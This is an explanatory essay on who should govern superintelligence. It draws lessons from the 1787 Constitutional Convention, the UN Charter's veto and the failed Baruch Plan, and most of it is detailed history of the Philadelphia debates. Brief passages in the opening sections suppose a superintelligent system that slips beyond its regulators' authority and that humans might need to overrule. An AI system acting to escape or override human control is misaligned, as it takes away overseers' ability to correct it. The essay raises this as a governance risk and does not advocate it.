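# What the founding of the US Constitution, the United Nations and atomic control can teach about who should control superintelligence

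## Why compare control of superintelligence with the founding of political institutions?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No publicly available system meets that description, but several companies are trying to build one. People who expect them to succeed ask who will direct it and under what rules. Some look for guidance in earlier cases where a small group tried to write lasting rules quickly. Three examples are the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia in 1787, the drafting of the United Nations Charter in 1944 and 1945, and the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority.

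Choosing who directs a superintelligence is partly choosing who will make later decisions, and the delegates in Philadelphia and San Francisco faced a choice of that kind. A system able to out-plan and out-invent every human organisation would give whoever directs it a large say over all later rules, including the rules about the system itself. Product regulation is a weaker comparison, even though AI, like aircraft, drugs and reactors, is something that companies make and sell. A regulator who sets a bad standard for aircraft can usually set a better one after the first crash, because the regulator still exists and still has authority over the manufacturer. With superintelligence, the regulator might lose that authority and be unable to correct a first mistake.

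### Founding moments, lock-in and entrenchment

A founding moment is a short period in which a small group writes the rules for making later decisions. The people who draft those rules are called framers, a word Americans usually keep for the men who drafted the Constitution in 1787, but it applies equally well to the diplomats who drafted the UN Charter in 1945 and the advisers behind the Baruch Plan. A constitution or treaty takes effect only after ratification, its formal approval, so framers have to write something that other people will accept.

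Lock-in is a state in which a decision has become very hard or impossible to reverse. It can come about by rule, by power or by circumstance. Suppose five friends buy a holiday cottage and sign an agreement that nobody may sell it, or change the agreement, unless all five consent. When they sign, the clause protects everyone, since none of them knows who will later fall out with whom. Twenty years later the roof leaks and four of them want to sell, but the fifth, who uses the cottage every weekend, refuses. The four cannot vote the clause away, because it also covers changes to itself. This is lock-in by rule, or entrenchment, in which a text makes its own amendment difficult. If the fifth friend had instead changed the locks and kept the others out, the lock-in would have come from power. If the five had agreed to knock the cottage down, it would have come from circumstance, because no later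 agreement could bring the building back.

Each friend in the example holds a veto, the power of one member to block a decision that the others support. This kind of entrenchment can be useful as well as harmful. People entrench what they fear losing, and they may have good reason to. For example, the fifth friend may be the only one who remembers why the clause was a good idea.

How hard a text is to change also depends on more than its wording. In *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?*, the historian Jill Lepore (2026) argues that the US Constitution badly needs updating and traces how the obstacles to amendment emerged. In the Harvard Political Review interview *Divided We Fall*, she adds that Americans have held no state constitutional conventions on any significant scale since the 1980s and increasingly do not trust one another enough to deliberate in the same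 room. If she is right, a founding text can become harder to amend even while its amendment clause stays unchanged.

Lock-in matters most where the original decision was contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone another way. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, which rests on only twenty hours of research, Matthew van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively judge that some veto for the great powers was close to inevitable in 1945, but that France's permanent seat, and the veto that went with it, was highly contingent. Winston Churchill wanted a second European power to balance American influence, and France itself needed persuading, yet it has now held the seat for more than eighty years.

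### The decisions at issue

The most immediate decision is who directs the first superintelligent systems, which includes setting their goals and deciding whose instructions they follow when instructions conflict. Unless someone intervenes, the company that trains the systems will direct them. Governments could take over, alone or together. Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have the pace decided by a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and answers to neither the AI companies nor national governments. Will Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across society could pass to machines, leaving no human group in charge of the systems.

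Who can overrule the director is a separate decision. Political founders have generally given the power to direct and the power to overrule to different people or bodies. An American president commands the army, for example, but Congress can refuse to fund it. Overruling someone requires the legal right to do so, enough information to know when to use it, and a practical means of enforcing the order. A company board might have the right but lack the information. A foreign government might learn enough from spies or published tests but have no legal right to intervene. With superintelligence, people may have to overrule the system itself, which no earlier founders had to consider.

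The framers of rules for superintelligence also have to choose what to fix early and what to leave open. They could decide at the start who has a vote, which uses of the systems are banned, and what would require everyone to stop. They could leave for later how to share the wealth, who may claim resources in space, and whether AI systems should have any legal rights. Rules written early may be based on very little knowledge. But if a question is left open, whoever holds power when it comes up again will decide it, and that may be a much smaller group than the one that postponed it. Much of the disagreement about founding rules for AI is over which of these risks is worse.

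How useful the comparison is depends on how fast AI progresses. Many people who worry about lock-in expect an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. In that case, the arrangements in place at the start could settle a great deal before legislatures had time to revise them. If progress is slower, legislatures will have many chances to correct early mistakes, and the long history of regulating railways or electricity becomes a better guide than the founding of a state. Some proposals set their terms by an earlier threshold than superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Framers who use this threshold have more time, but they know less about what they are governing.

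### Two foundings that succeeded and one that failed

Congress had authorised the Philadelphia convention only to revise the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement among the thirteen states. The National Constitution Center's *The Constitutional Convention of 1787* recounts that the fifty-five delegates instead rejected the Articles and wrote a new constitution between 25 May and 17 September 1787. They worked in closed sessions, according to the National Archives' *Constitution of the United States (1787)*. The constitution, which is still in force, took effect on 21 June 1788, when New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify it, according to the Library of Congress' *The United States Constitution*.

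In 1944, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on an outline of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* records that delegates of fifty nations completed the text in San Francisco between 25 April and 26 June 1945, and that it entered into force on 24 October. The Charter made those four states and France permanent members of the Security Council, the UN body responsible for keeping the peace, and gave each a veto. Russia now holds the Soviet seat.

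The Baruch Plan was the American proposal for international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under an international body instead of individual states. Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN on 14 June 1946. It included penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Both countries continued their weapons programmes.

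In all these cases, a few people made decisions with very high stakes while ignorant of much that would turn out to matter. San Francisco is a partial exception, since 850 delegates attended, or 3,500 people including staff. But the great powers had already agreed on the main lines of the UN Charter, and van der Merwe and Hadshar find that the United States and Britain did most of the work. For the Baruch Plan, a board of five consultants devised the scheme, which Baruch adopted with one major change. As for ignorance, the delegates in San Francisco signed a charter for world security twenty days before the first test of an atomic bomb.

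The Baruch Plan is worth including partly because it failed. Someone who studied only the Constitution and the UN Charter would learn how framers reach agreement but almost nothing about what happens when they can't. The plan is also the only one of the three cases that concerned a dangerous technology, which one party already had and another was racing to build. This makes it the closest in subject to superintelligence, and perhaps the least encouraging case because it failed.

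The three cases can suggest mechanisms that might also operate in a negotiation over AI, such as the way an early draft limits later bargaining. They cannot show how often foundings succeed, because people pick them for their likeness to the present. They are also not fully independent, since the veto that the Soviet Union defended in 1946 was the one it had obtained in the UN Charter a year before.

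### Who already draws the comparison

Some of the people building AI have themselves talked in terms of founding. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* recalls that Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told the New Yorker in 2016 that the company wanted "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. No such board came into being. In a later interview that The New Atlantis quotes, Altman instead described representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions meeting to "write a governing document" that developers such as OpenAI would follow. The change is significant because voters can replace the members of an elected board, but a governing document stays as its framers left it unless they include a workable way to change it.

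By April 2026 Altman had turned to another precedent, the American New Deal reforms of the 1930s. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A milder critic, who had worked in the US Senate in 2023 and 2024, credited the company with putting its ideas on paper but pointed out that most of them were old. Nine Senate policy forums had already discussed the same issues. This complaint is fair, though limited, and it also applies to talk of founding more generally, because people can say a new settlement is necessary without committing to a date for drafting it or a list of who may attend.

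Researchers have used the comparison more systematically. Van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote their note on the Charter because they expected advanced AI to lead to some international agreement and wanted to know how earlier ones had come about. Forethought, which published the note, studies the transition to advanced AI. Its page *Articles by William MacAskill* lists a January 2026 proposal by MacAskill, a philosopher, for "a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", which would be a founding moment scheduled in advance.

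Other writers call the present a "constitutional moment", a time when a society has to renegotiate its basic structures rather than just conduct everyday politics within them. One reason they give is how much AI could change and how fast. Another is that rulers have always needed millions of people to do the work, fight the wars and carry out the orders, which has given ordinary people some power over them. AI that could do all of that would weaken this power, even if the wording of every constitution stayed the same.

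A constitutional moment in this sense could last for decades and need not involve a convention or a document. Many of its decisions might come from people who don't know they are framers. Allison Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a small number of private firms are already writing the rules of a new constitution through the way they build their systems, while the people who live under those rules have "no exit and no voice". If Stanger is right, anyone waiting for an AI equivalent of the Philadelphia convention may overlook the decisions these firms are already making. The older cases still help us understand such a process, but less directly, because nobody in it has to submit a draft for ratification.

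### The situation in late 2026

As of December 2026, a few companies hold the strongest AI models, some of them unreleased, and no international body has authority over them. In July, as UN meetings on the subject opened in Geneva, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for an international AI agency, arguing that the technology's direction matters too much to leave to a handful of companies or a small number of powerful states. However, a small number of powerful states settled the main terms of the UN Charter.

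The most prominent recent call for agreement came from the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November he said that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would cover the ability to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

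The word "always" makes this a proposal for permanent human control, but the principle leaves open which humans. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future. The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, so its members would probably struggle to agree even on that.

Timing is a further problem. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027 but thinks AI systems able to build better AI without human involvement have "come a lot closer in recent months". Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

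Burnham has spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and plans to speak to Altman. Their companies are American or have an American parent, which gives the United States a position in any negotiation similar to the one it held in 1945 and 1946, when it put forward the drafts. In September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of international guardrails and wrote, in a post quoted by ABC News, that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president.

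## How did the Philadelphia convention of 1787 reach its decisions?

The delegates who met in Philadelphia already had a founding text, and much of their problem was that it was so hard to change. The Articles of Confederation, in force since 1781, gave each state one vote in a Congress that could not tax, regulate trade or compel a state to do anything. Congress had to ask the states for money, and they paid only some of it. Amending the Articles was nearly impossible because Article XIII required the consent of Congress and every state legislature. Rhode Island's refusal blocked a proposed import duty in 1782, and New York's conditions blocked a second proposal in 1786. That year Noah Webster, later famous for his dictionary, complained that while one state could defeat the other twelve, "our pretended union is but a name" (quoted by the Lehrman Institute).

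Several state legislatures printed paper money and gave relief to debtors. In Shays's Rebellion, indebted Massachusetts farmers took up arms to close the courts. How bad conditions were is disputed. The political theorist Jon Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, notes that the economy was prosperous, but thinks the widespread belief in a crisis matters more for explaining the convention than whether that belief was accurate.

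In September 1786, twelve delegates from five states met in Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. They were too few to settle anything, so they called for a wider convention in Philadelphia the following May. Congress endorsed the idea in February 1787, but only to revise the Articles of Confederation.

### Who came and how they voted

State legislatures chose the delegates, except in South Carolina, where the legislature left the choice to the governor. Rhode Island refused to send anyone. New Hampshire's delegates did not arrive until 23 July, and by then two of New York's three had gone home in protest. The third, Alexander Hamilton, could not cast the state's vote alone, so no more than eleven states voted on any question. All the delegates were white men, most were well off and nearly half owned slaves. Women, enslaved people and Native nations had no say in choosing the delegates,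 and debtors who wanted paper money had almost no one to speak for them at the convention.

Each state had one vote, as in Congress, so Delaware counted for as much as Virginia, which had more than twelve times its population. According to Teaching American History's *CC Day 3*, which reproduces James Madison's notes of the debates, Gouverneur Morris and other Pennsylvanians wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote from the start. The Virginians talked them out of it because they feared a quarrel and thought it would be easier to persuade the small states to give up equality during the debates than to force them to do so beforehand. This was probably a mistake for the Virginians. *Small States and Constitution Making* lists voting by state as one of four reasons why the small states did so well, along with their cohesion, their firmness and the credibility of their threats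 not to ratify.

Other rules made it easy for delegates to change position. Rufus King of Massachusetts objected to recording how individuals voted, because opinions would change often and the minutes would fill with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia added that such a record would discourage members from changing their minds and would later help opponents of whatever they produced. The convention agreed without dissent not to keep one. The next day, as Madison recorded in *Tuesday, May 29*, it banned members from publishing or passing on anything said in the room, and allowed a majority to reopen any settled question on a day's notice. For the first weeks, the delegates also met as a "Committee of the Whole", in which they voted on recommendations that the same delegates would then consider as the convention. Several delegations voted on an important question three or four times before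 their vote was final.

Thomas Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, called the convention's secrecy "so abominable a precedent", according to Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*. Madison thought it prudent, and said long afterwards that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stand their ground. Elster believes both were partly right. In his view, secrecy improves discussion because people can admit that an opponent has persuaded them, but it also makes hard bargaining easier because they have less need to pretend that their proposals serve the public good. He thinks Philadelphia had too little publicity and the French assembly of 1789, which debated before a crowd, had too much.

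### The Virginia Plan

Madison had prepared for the convention more thoroughly than anyone else. He had studied the confederacies of ancient and modern Europe and written a memorandum on the vices of the American one. Most delegations arrived late, but the Virginians came on time and spent the eleven days before enough states had arrived to begin turning his ideas into fifteen resolutions.

Edmund Randolph, Virginia's governor, presented these resolutions on 29 May. The first proposed only to correct and enlarge the Articles. The rest described a new government with a national executive, courts and a legislature of two houses, both apportioned by population or by contributions. The legislature could veto state laws and use force against a disobedient state. The delegates exceeded their instructions the next day, their second of real business. They voted by six states to one, with one divided,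 for a "supreme" national legislature, executive and judiciary, according to Teaching American History's *The Madison-Sherman Exchange*.

From then on the delegates mostly debated amendments to Virginia's text. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina submitted a complete draft on the same day as Randolph, but the convention sent it to the committee and never debated it as a plan. Opponents of Virginia's plan didn't offer their alternative, the New Jersey Plan, until 15 June. It would have kept a single house with equal votes and given it power to tax imports and regulate trade, which might well have satisfied Congress's instructions. It lost four days later, by seven states to three with Maryland divided, in a vote that Teaching American History's *CC Day 22* treats as the plan's defeat. By then the delegates had spent more than two weeks on the details of Virginia's plan.

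Madison set the agenda but did not control the result. On 31 May the convention voted seven to three against a proposal he supported, that the first house should choose the second. In July it rejected the veto over state laws, which he regarded as essential. His largest defeat was over the Senate.

### Equal votes in the Senate

*L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (Elster, 2005) distinguishes arguing, which is trying to persuade others with reasons that seem valid, from bargaining, which is exchanging promises and threats, where the threats have to seem credible. The two can be hard to tell apart in a transcript, because a delegate who wants more power for his state will usually appeal to fairness, and one who threatens to walk out may call it a warning. A workable test is to ask whether the side that gave way had changed its mind about the merits or feared ending up with no agreement.

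Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed on 11 June that states should have seats in proportion to their population in the first house and one vote each in the second. "Everything depends on this," he said, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Monday, June 11, 1787*. The motion failed by six states to five.

Teaching American History's *CC Day 32* records the debate of 30 June over whether each state should have an equal vote in the second house. James Wilson of Pennsylvania calculated that under equal votes seven states with 24 of every 90 Americans could overrule the other six, and asked whether the government was for men or "for the imaginary beings called States". Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut answered that the few needed a check to save them from destruction by the many, and that the large states would be safe enough in the first house. Madison replied that a majority of states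 could still obstruct a majority of the people, or extort concessions from it. He also thought the quarrel misconceived, because the states' interests divided less by size than by whether they had slaves.

Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith". He added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone. Five days later Morris replied that the country must be united, and that if persuasion did not unite it, the sword would. Elster uses this exchange to illustrate threat-based bargaining and notes that both sides afterwards rephrased their threats as warnings.

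On 2 July the states split five to five, with Georgia divided, on whether each state should have an equal vote in the Senate. Madison's *Monday, July 2* records that the convention referred the question to a committee with one member from each state. Wilson objected that such a committee would decide by the rule in dispute. He had a point, and the choice of members also hurt his side, because the committee included Bedford and other firm defenders of equality but not Wilson, Madison or King. In the committee, Sherman suggested that each state should have an equal vote in the Senate, but that no measure should pass unless the states in favour also held a majority of the inhabitants. The committee gave this little attention, according to the Quill Project's text of the notes. It recommended equal votes and, in exchange, gave the first house sole control over bills to raise or spend money.

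The deal passed on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided two against two, according to Madison's *Monday, July 16*. Had either of the deal's Massachusetts supporters voted the other way, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed, as it had a fortnight earlier. But New York was absent, and Randolph thought it would have sided with the small states, so the outcome was less accidental than the count suggests. The next morning, members from the large states met to consider resistance. Some wanted to propose their own constitution, others preferred to yield, and the meeting ended in what Madison called "vague conversation".

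Bargaining power settled the question of whether states would have equal votes in the Senate. Neither Madison nor Wilson ever accepted that equal votes were just. Madison's *Saturday, July 7* records that Elbridge Gerry, one of the two Massachusetts delegates who voted for them, said he would rather agree to them than have no accommodation. In a letter quoted in the National Park Service's *June 11, 1787*, Gerry expected force to decide matters if agreement did not. Argument probably made some difference to North Carolina, which voted against equality on 2 July and for it on 16 July. Its delegate William Davie had complained on 30 June that a Senate apportioned by population would start with ninety members, too many to do its work, though he also feared that a Senate representing the states would repeat the old Congress. He added that the union was "partly federal, partly national", and that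 its government might act on the states in some respects and on the people in others. This gave supporters of the compromise a respectable reason for it, though Davie also sat on the committee that made the deal.

In exchange, the large states had received the first house's exclusive right over money bills, but the framers later went back on this, as Elster (2015) notes in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*. The final text requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives but lets the Senate amend them. An assembly that meets once and then dissolves has few ways to make its members honour a trade.

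### Slavery, representation and trade

If seats were to be based on population, the delegates had to decide whether to count enslaved people. Congress had suggested in 1783 that three-fifths of them be counted when setting each state's financial contribution. On 11 June the convention voted nine states to two, almost without debate, to use the same fraction for representation, but on 11 July a majority voted it down.

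The next day Davie told the convention that North Carolina would never join on terms that counted slaves at less than three-fifths, and that if the northern states meant to exclude slaves from the count "the business was at an end". Morris replied that the people of Pennsylvania would never agree to a representation of slaves. In the version in Teaching American History's *CC Day 40*, Wilson then suggested that the text tie representation to direct taxation and count slaves only in the rule for taxation. The number of seats would be the same, but people would take less offence. South Carolina and Georgia voted to count slaves in full and lost by eight to two. The three-fifths rule, in Wilson's wording, then passed by six to two, with Massachusetts and South Carolina divided.

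The delegates bargained their way to the rule and attached a principle to it afterwards. They offered reasons for it, chiefly that population measured wealth and that slaves produced wealth. But tying representation to taxes cost the South little, since Gerry and others expected import duties to provide most of the government's revenue. King warned against giving way to threats of separation. If the southern states threatened to leave while they were weak, he asked, would their threats be less effective "when force shall back their demands"?

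The slave trade came before the convention through a drafting committee. In late July the convention adjourned for ten days while the five-man Committee of Detail, chaired by John Rutledge of South Carolina, turned its resolutions into a constitution. The committee had considerable freedom. On 16 July Rutledge had proposed that a committee list Congress's powers, which were vaguely worded, but the vote was tied and the proposal failed. The committee's draft of 6 August included a list anyway. The draft also forbade Congress ever to ban or tax the import of slaves, and required a two-thirds majority for shipping regulations, which northern merchants wanted and southern planters feared.

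Madison's notes for 21 and 22 August record that two slaveholders, Luther Martin of Maryland and Mason, attacked the slave trade on moral grounds. Rutledge answered that religion and humanity had nothing to do with the question, which was whether the southern states would join the union. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, a cousin of Charles Pinckney, pointed out that Virginia would profit from a ban because its slaves would rise in value. Sherman disliked the trade but thought it better to allow it than to lose the southern states.

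Morris suggested putting the disputed clauses together so that North and South could strike a bargain. A committee with one member from each state then proposed protecting the slave trade until 1800 and letting a simple majority pass shipping laws. On 25 August General Pinckney moved to extend the date to 1808. Madison objected that twenty years of the trade would do all the harm anyone could fear from it, but the motion passed by seven states to four, with New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut in favour and Virginia against. Four days later the convention dropped the two-thirds rule for shipping laws, with South Carolina's support. This is the convention's clearest case of bargaining, since each side gave up something it cared about less than what it gained.

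The delegates were uneasy about what they had done, and hid it by keeping the words "slave" and "slavery" out of the text. The clause on the slave trade refers instead to the "Importation of such Persons" as the existing states think proper to admit. The delegates avoided the words partly because some of them expected slavery to end, according to Teaching American History's *Introducing a Fateful Compromise*.

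### The Electoral College

The convention had more trouble deciding how to choose a president. It began with election by the national legislature, as in the Virginia Plan, switched to electors on 19 July and switched back five days later. Election by the people lost nine states to one. Elster reports the political scientist William Riker's explanation that the delegates' preferences formed a cycle. There were three methods (a separate vote of each house, a joint vote of both houses, or electors in proportion to population), and for each one a majority preferred one of the other two. In such a cycle, more discussion of the same options may never produce a winner.

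On 31 August the convention sent the question of how to choose the president to yet another committee with one member from each state. On 4 September the committee proposed that each state appoint, in whatever way its legislature chose, as many electors as it had senators and representatives together. If no candidate won a majority, the Senate would choose from the five leading candidates. Many delegates disliked giving the Senate so much power, and on 6 September the convention moved the final choice to the House, with each state casting one vote.

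Delegates ruled out many options by argument. They worried that a president chosen by the legislature would be subservient to it, particularly if he wanted re-election. This concern was about how the office would work, not about which states would gain. Madison even preferred a direct popular vote, although he knew it would hurt the South, where slaves could not vote. Elster records him saying that, as a southerner, he was willing to make the sacrifice.

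The committee's formula for choosing the president was a bargain over influence among the states. Each state received as many electors as it had senators and representatives combined. This extended the July compromise to presidential elections, giving small states more electors than their populations warranted, while the three-fifths rule gave slave states extra electors too. King explained that the large states would have the advantage in nominating candidates and the small states in the final choice. The committee drew up the formula in four days, after the convention had met for more than three months and when most delegates wanted to go home.

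### Nine states instead of thirteen

Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to approve any change. Rhode Island had not attended the convention, and nobody expected its legislature to agree, so the framers replaced the rule. The Virginia Plan had proposed that assemblies elected for the purpose, rather than the state legislatures, should approve the new constitution, and the convention accepted this on 23 July. On 31 August it set the number of states required at nine, by a vote of eight to three. Randolph had recommended nine as a familiar figure, since Congress needed nine votes for its most important decisions.

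Article VII makes the Constitution binding only "between the States so ratifying the Same", so a state that refused to ratify would not be bound. But it would be left alone outside the new union, whereas under the Articles its refusal would have kept the old union in place for everyone. Elster calls instructions given to an assembly from above "upstream constraints", and observes that they do not constrain an assembly that can ignore them. He counts three instructions that the framers broke: to revise the Articles instead of replacing them, to go through the legislatures, and to obtain unanimity.

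Madison defended what the convention had done in the *Federalist*, the essays that he, Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win over New York. In No. 40 he argued that the convention had only made a recommendation, which was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" until the people approved it. He also called it absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve. In No. 43 he appealed to necessity and self-preservation. The argument that the convention had only made a recommendation is stronger than the appeal to necessity, because necessity can excuse almost anything and the existing Congress was still functioning, if badly. Congress passed the document on to the states in September without endorsing it.

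### The demand for a bill of rights

On 12 September, five days before the end, Mason asked for a bill of rights and said the delegates could prepare one in a few hours. No state voted for it. Madison's notes contain very little about the reasons, as the Jack Miller Center's *The Constitutional Convention* observes. Sherman thought the states' own declarations of rights were sufficient. Hamilton later argued in *Federalist* No. 84 that a bill of rights would be unnecessary and even dangerous, because forbidding Congress to restrict the press might imply that it otherwise had that power. Mason, Gerry and Randolph refused to sign the Constitution.

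The framers' omission of a bill of rights nearly led the states to reject the Constitution. In Massachusetts, where opponents probably had a majority when the state's convention met, supporters promised to recommend amendments after ratification and won by 187 votes to 168. Other states copied the method. Virginia ratified by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27, both with long lists of proposed amendments, and then called for a second general convention.

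Madison had thought a bill of rights would be of little use, but he promised to support one while running for Congress against James Monroe, and he introduced his proposals on 8 June 1789. They included most of the protections for individuals that the states had asked for, but left out nearly all the changes that would have weakened the new government, such as limits on its power to tax. Ten amendments took effect in December 1791. Jefferson's letters may have helped to persuade Madison, but the timing had more to do with bargaining with the Constitution's opponents, who had enough votes to threaten ratification and, later, to make a second convention plausible.

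### Was it a coup?

Jillson (1984), in *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*, traces suspicion of the framers' motives to J. Allen Smith, who argued in 1907 that they meant to preserve the rule of the propertied class, and to the historian Charles Beard, who developed the argument in 1913. Jillson found that voting coalitions formed around principles at some stages and material interests at others. Elster says few scholars now accept Beard's claim that the framers acted mainly for their own financial gain, although statistical studies suggest such interests had some influence.

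Michael Klarman, a legal historian at Harvard, makes a stronger version of the argument in *The Framers' Coup* (2016), one that does not depend on private greed. In his account, the delegates were far more nationalist and less democratic than the public. They wanted to stop state legislatures from relieving debtors and printing money, so they used large electoral districts, long terms and an indirectly elected Senate to insulate the new government from the voters who had demanded those things. Secrecy kept the public from objecting until the text was complete, and voters then had to accept or reject it as a whole.

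The notes support much of this. On 2 July Morris told the convention that the Senate needed an "aristocratic spirit" and that senators should serve for life without pay. He probably wouldn't have said this in public. The convention instead gave senators six-year terms and a salary.

The main defence comes from the ratifying conventions. Voters elected their members, New York let every free adult man vote, and the public debates went on for months. In Virginia the two sides argued for more than three weeks. Teaching American History's *Day-by-Day Summary of the Virginia Ratifying Convention* records Madison urging delegates to consider the Constitution on its merits, and another supporter listing ten reasons for it, from commerce to the defects of the Articles of Confederation. Two of the ten were warnings that rejection would destroy the union.

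People could also refuse to ratify the Constitution. North Carolina's convention did so in August 1788, by 184 votes to 84, and Rhode Island's voters overwhelmingly rejected it in a referendum that its supporters boycotted. Both states were still outside the union when George Washington became president. North Carolina joined in November 1789, after Congress had proposed the Bill of Rights. Rhode Island followed in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, soon after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade.

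Klarman's charge of a "coup" is therefore more convincing about the drafting than about the ratification, though ratification also involved abuses. In Philadelphia, a crowd dragged two reluctant members into the Pennsylvania assembly so that it had the quorum to call a convention. "Coup" suggests a seizure of power, but the framers had none until the state conventions gave it to them. They did break the Articles of Confederation's rule for amendments, and the people who approved the breach were mostly free men. The enslaved people whose numbers increased the South's seats had no vote on either the Articles or the Constitution.

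## How did five states get a veto in the UN Charter?

The Philadelphia framers got rid of a rule that let any one state block a change the others wanted. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace, had a similar rule. The diplomats who designed the United Nations let only the strongest states keep that power.

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, required every member present to agree to most decisions of its Council or Assembly. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) counts up to fifteen vetoes in the Council and fifty-eight in the Assembly. After invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan used its own vote to defeat a resolution condemning it. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League recommended sanctions but no military action. It did expel the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet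 leader, resented the expulsion and later cited it as a reason for wanting a broad veto in the UN.

President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, but the United States never joined. Article X of the League's Covenant committed members to defend one another's territory, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned that this would take away Congress's power to declare war. Thirty-five of the forty-nine Republican senators would have accepted the treaty if it included a statement that Congress could order a withdrawal. Wilson refused, and the treaty never won the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate.

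American planners therefore wanted a body that had fewer vetoes than the League and could call on armed force. They also knew the Senate would probably reject any treaty that could send Americans to war without their government's consent. Giving a veto only to the great powers met both requirements.

### Planning in Washington

Leo Pasvolsky, a refugee from Russia who worked at the State Department, began planning for an international body in 1939. The work lapsed when war broke out and resumed in earnest in early 1942. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, a special subcommittee then met forty-five times in nine months and sent President Franklin Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943.

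Sumner Welles, the department's second-ranking official, wanted to divide authority among regional blocs, while his superior, Cordell Hull, wanted a central body led by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Washington Monthly's *Don't Let Putin's War Break the UN* (2022) recounts how Hull won. Welles had drunkenly propositioned several railway porters in 1940, and when the press seemed about to publish the story in 1943, Hull told Roosevelt to choose between the two men. Welles resigned, and Pasvolsky's later drafts described a single organisation. The scandal's effect on the design is hard to judge, because Roosevelt also liked the idea of the four powers acting as the world's policemen.

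On 29 December 1943 Hull sent Roosevelt a plan with the main parts of the later Charter: a small council for security, an assembly of all members, a court and specialised agencies. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943) shows that its drafters had not yet decided on a veto. They offered two rules for imposing a settlement or using force. The first required all four powers to agree. The second required only three, and the outvoted power might have to take part or might only have to avoid obstructing the others. The council could open an investigation or make recommendations by an ordinary two-thirds vote. Under every version, a state directly involved in a dispute would lose its vote on it.

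Hull told Roosevelt in a memorandum that the whole plan assumed the four powers would consider themselves "morally bound not to go to war against each other". If they kept to that, it would hardly matter whether one of them could veto action against itself. Roosevelt wrote "OK FDR" on the memorandum on 3 February 1944.

### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

The four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks in two rounds because the Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, would not meet with Japan's enemy China. The Soviet delegates took part from 21 August to 28 September and the Chinese from 29 September to 7 October. The proposals they agreed on, reproduced in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, called for a Security Council of eleven, with permanent seats for the four and, "in due course", for France. The assembly would elect the other six members for two-year terms, and every member of the organisation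 would have to carry out the Council's decisions.

All of this went into the Charter the following year. Hull wrote in his memoirs that the agreed text contained every essential point of the draft he had given the British and the Soviets beforehand, which makes the Charter sound more American than it was. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, relying on a study of the British Foreign Office, find that Britain let the Americans take credit for shared work to keep American voters' support.

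But the conference left the Council's voting rule undecided, and it came first on a U.S. State Department list of open questions. All four governments wanted a veto by this time, but they disagreed about whether a great power could use it in a dispute of its own. The Americans, British and Chinese said no, on the old principle that nobody should judge their own case. On 13 September the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, said his government would accept no such limit.

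James attributes the disagreement to how many allies each side expected to have on the Council. The United States could accept losing its vote now and then, because most of the Council would probably side with it anyway. The Soviet Union would have no allies there and could count only on its own vote. The American position was also softening. In January 1945 Roosevelt said he was worried about what would happen if the United States quarrelled with Mexico and the Council took up the matter without an American vote.

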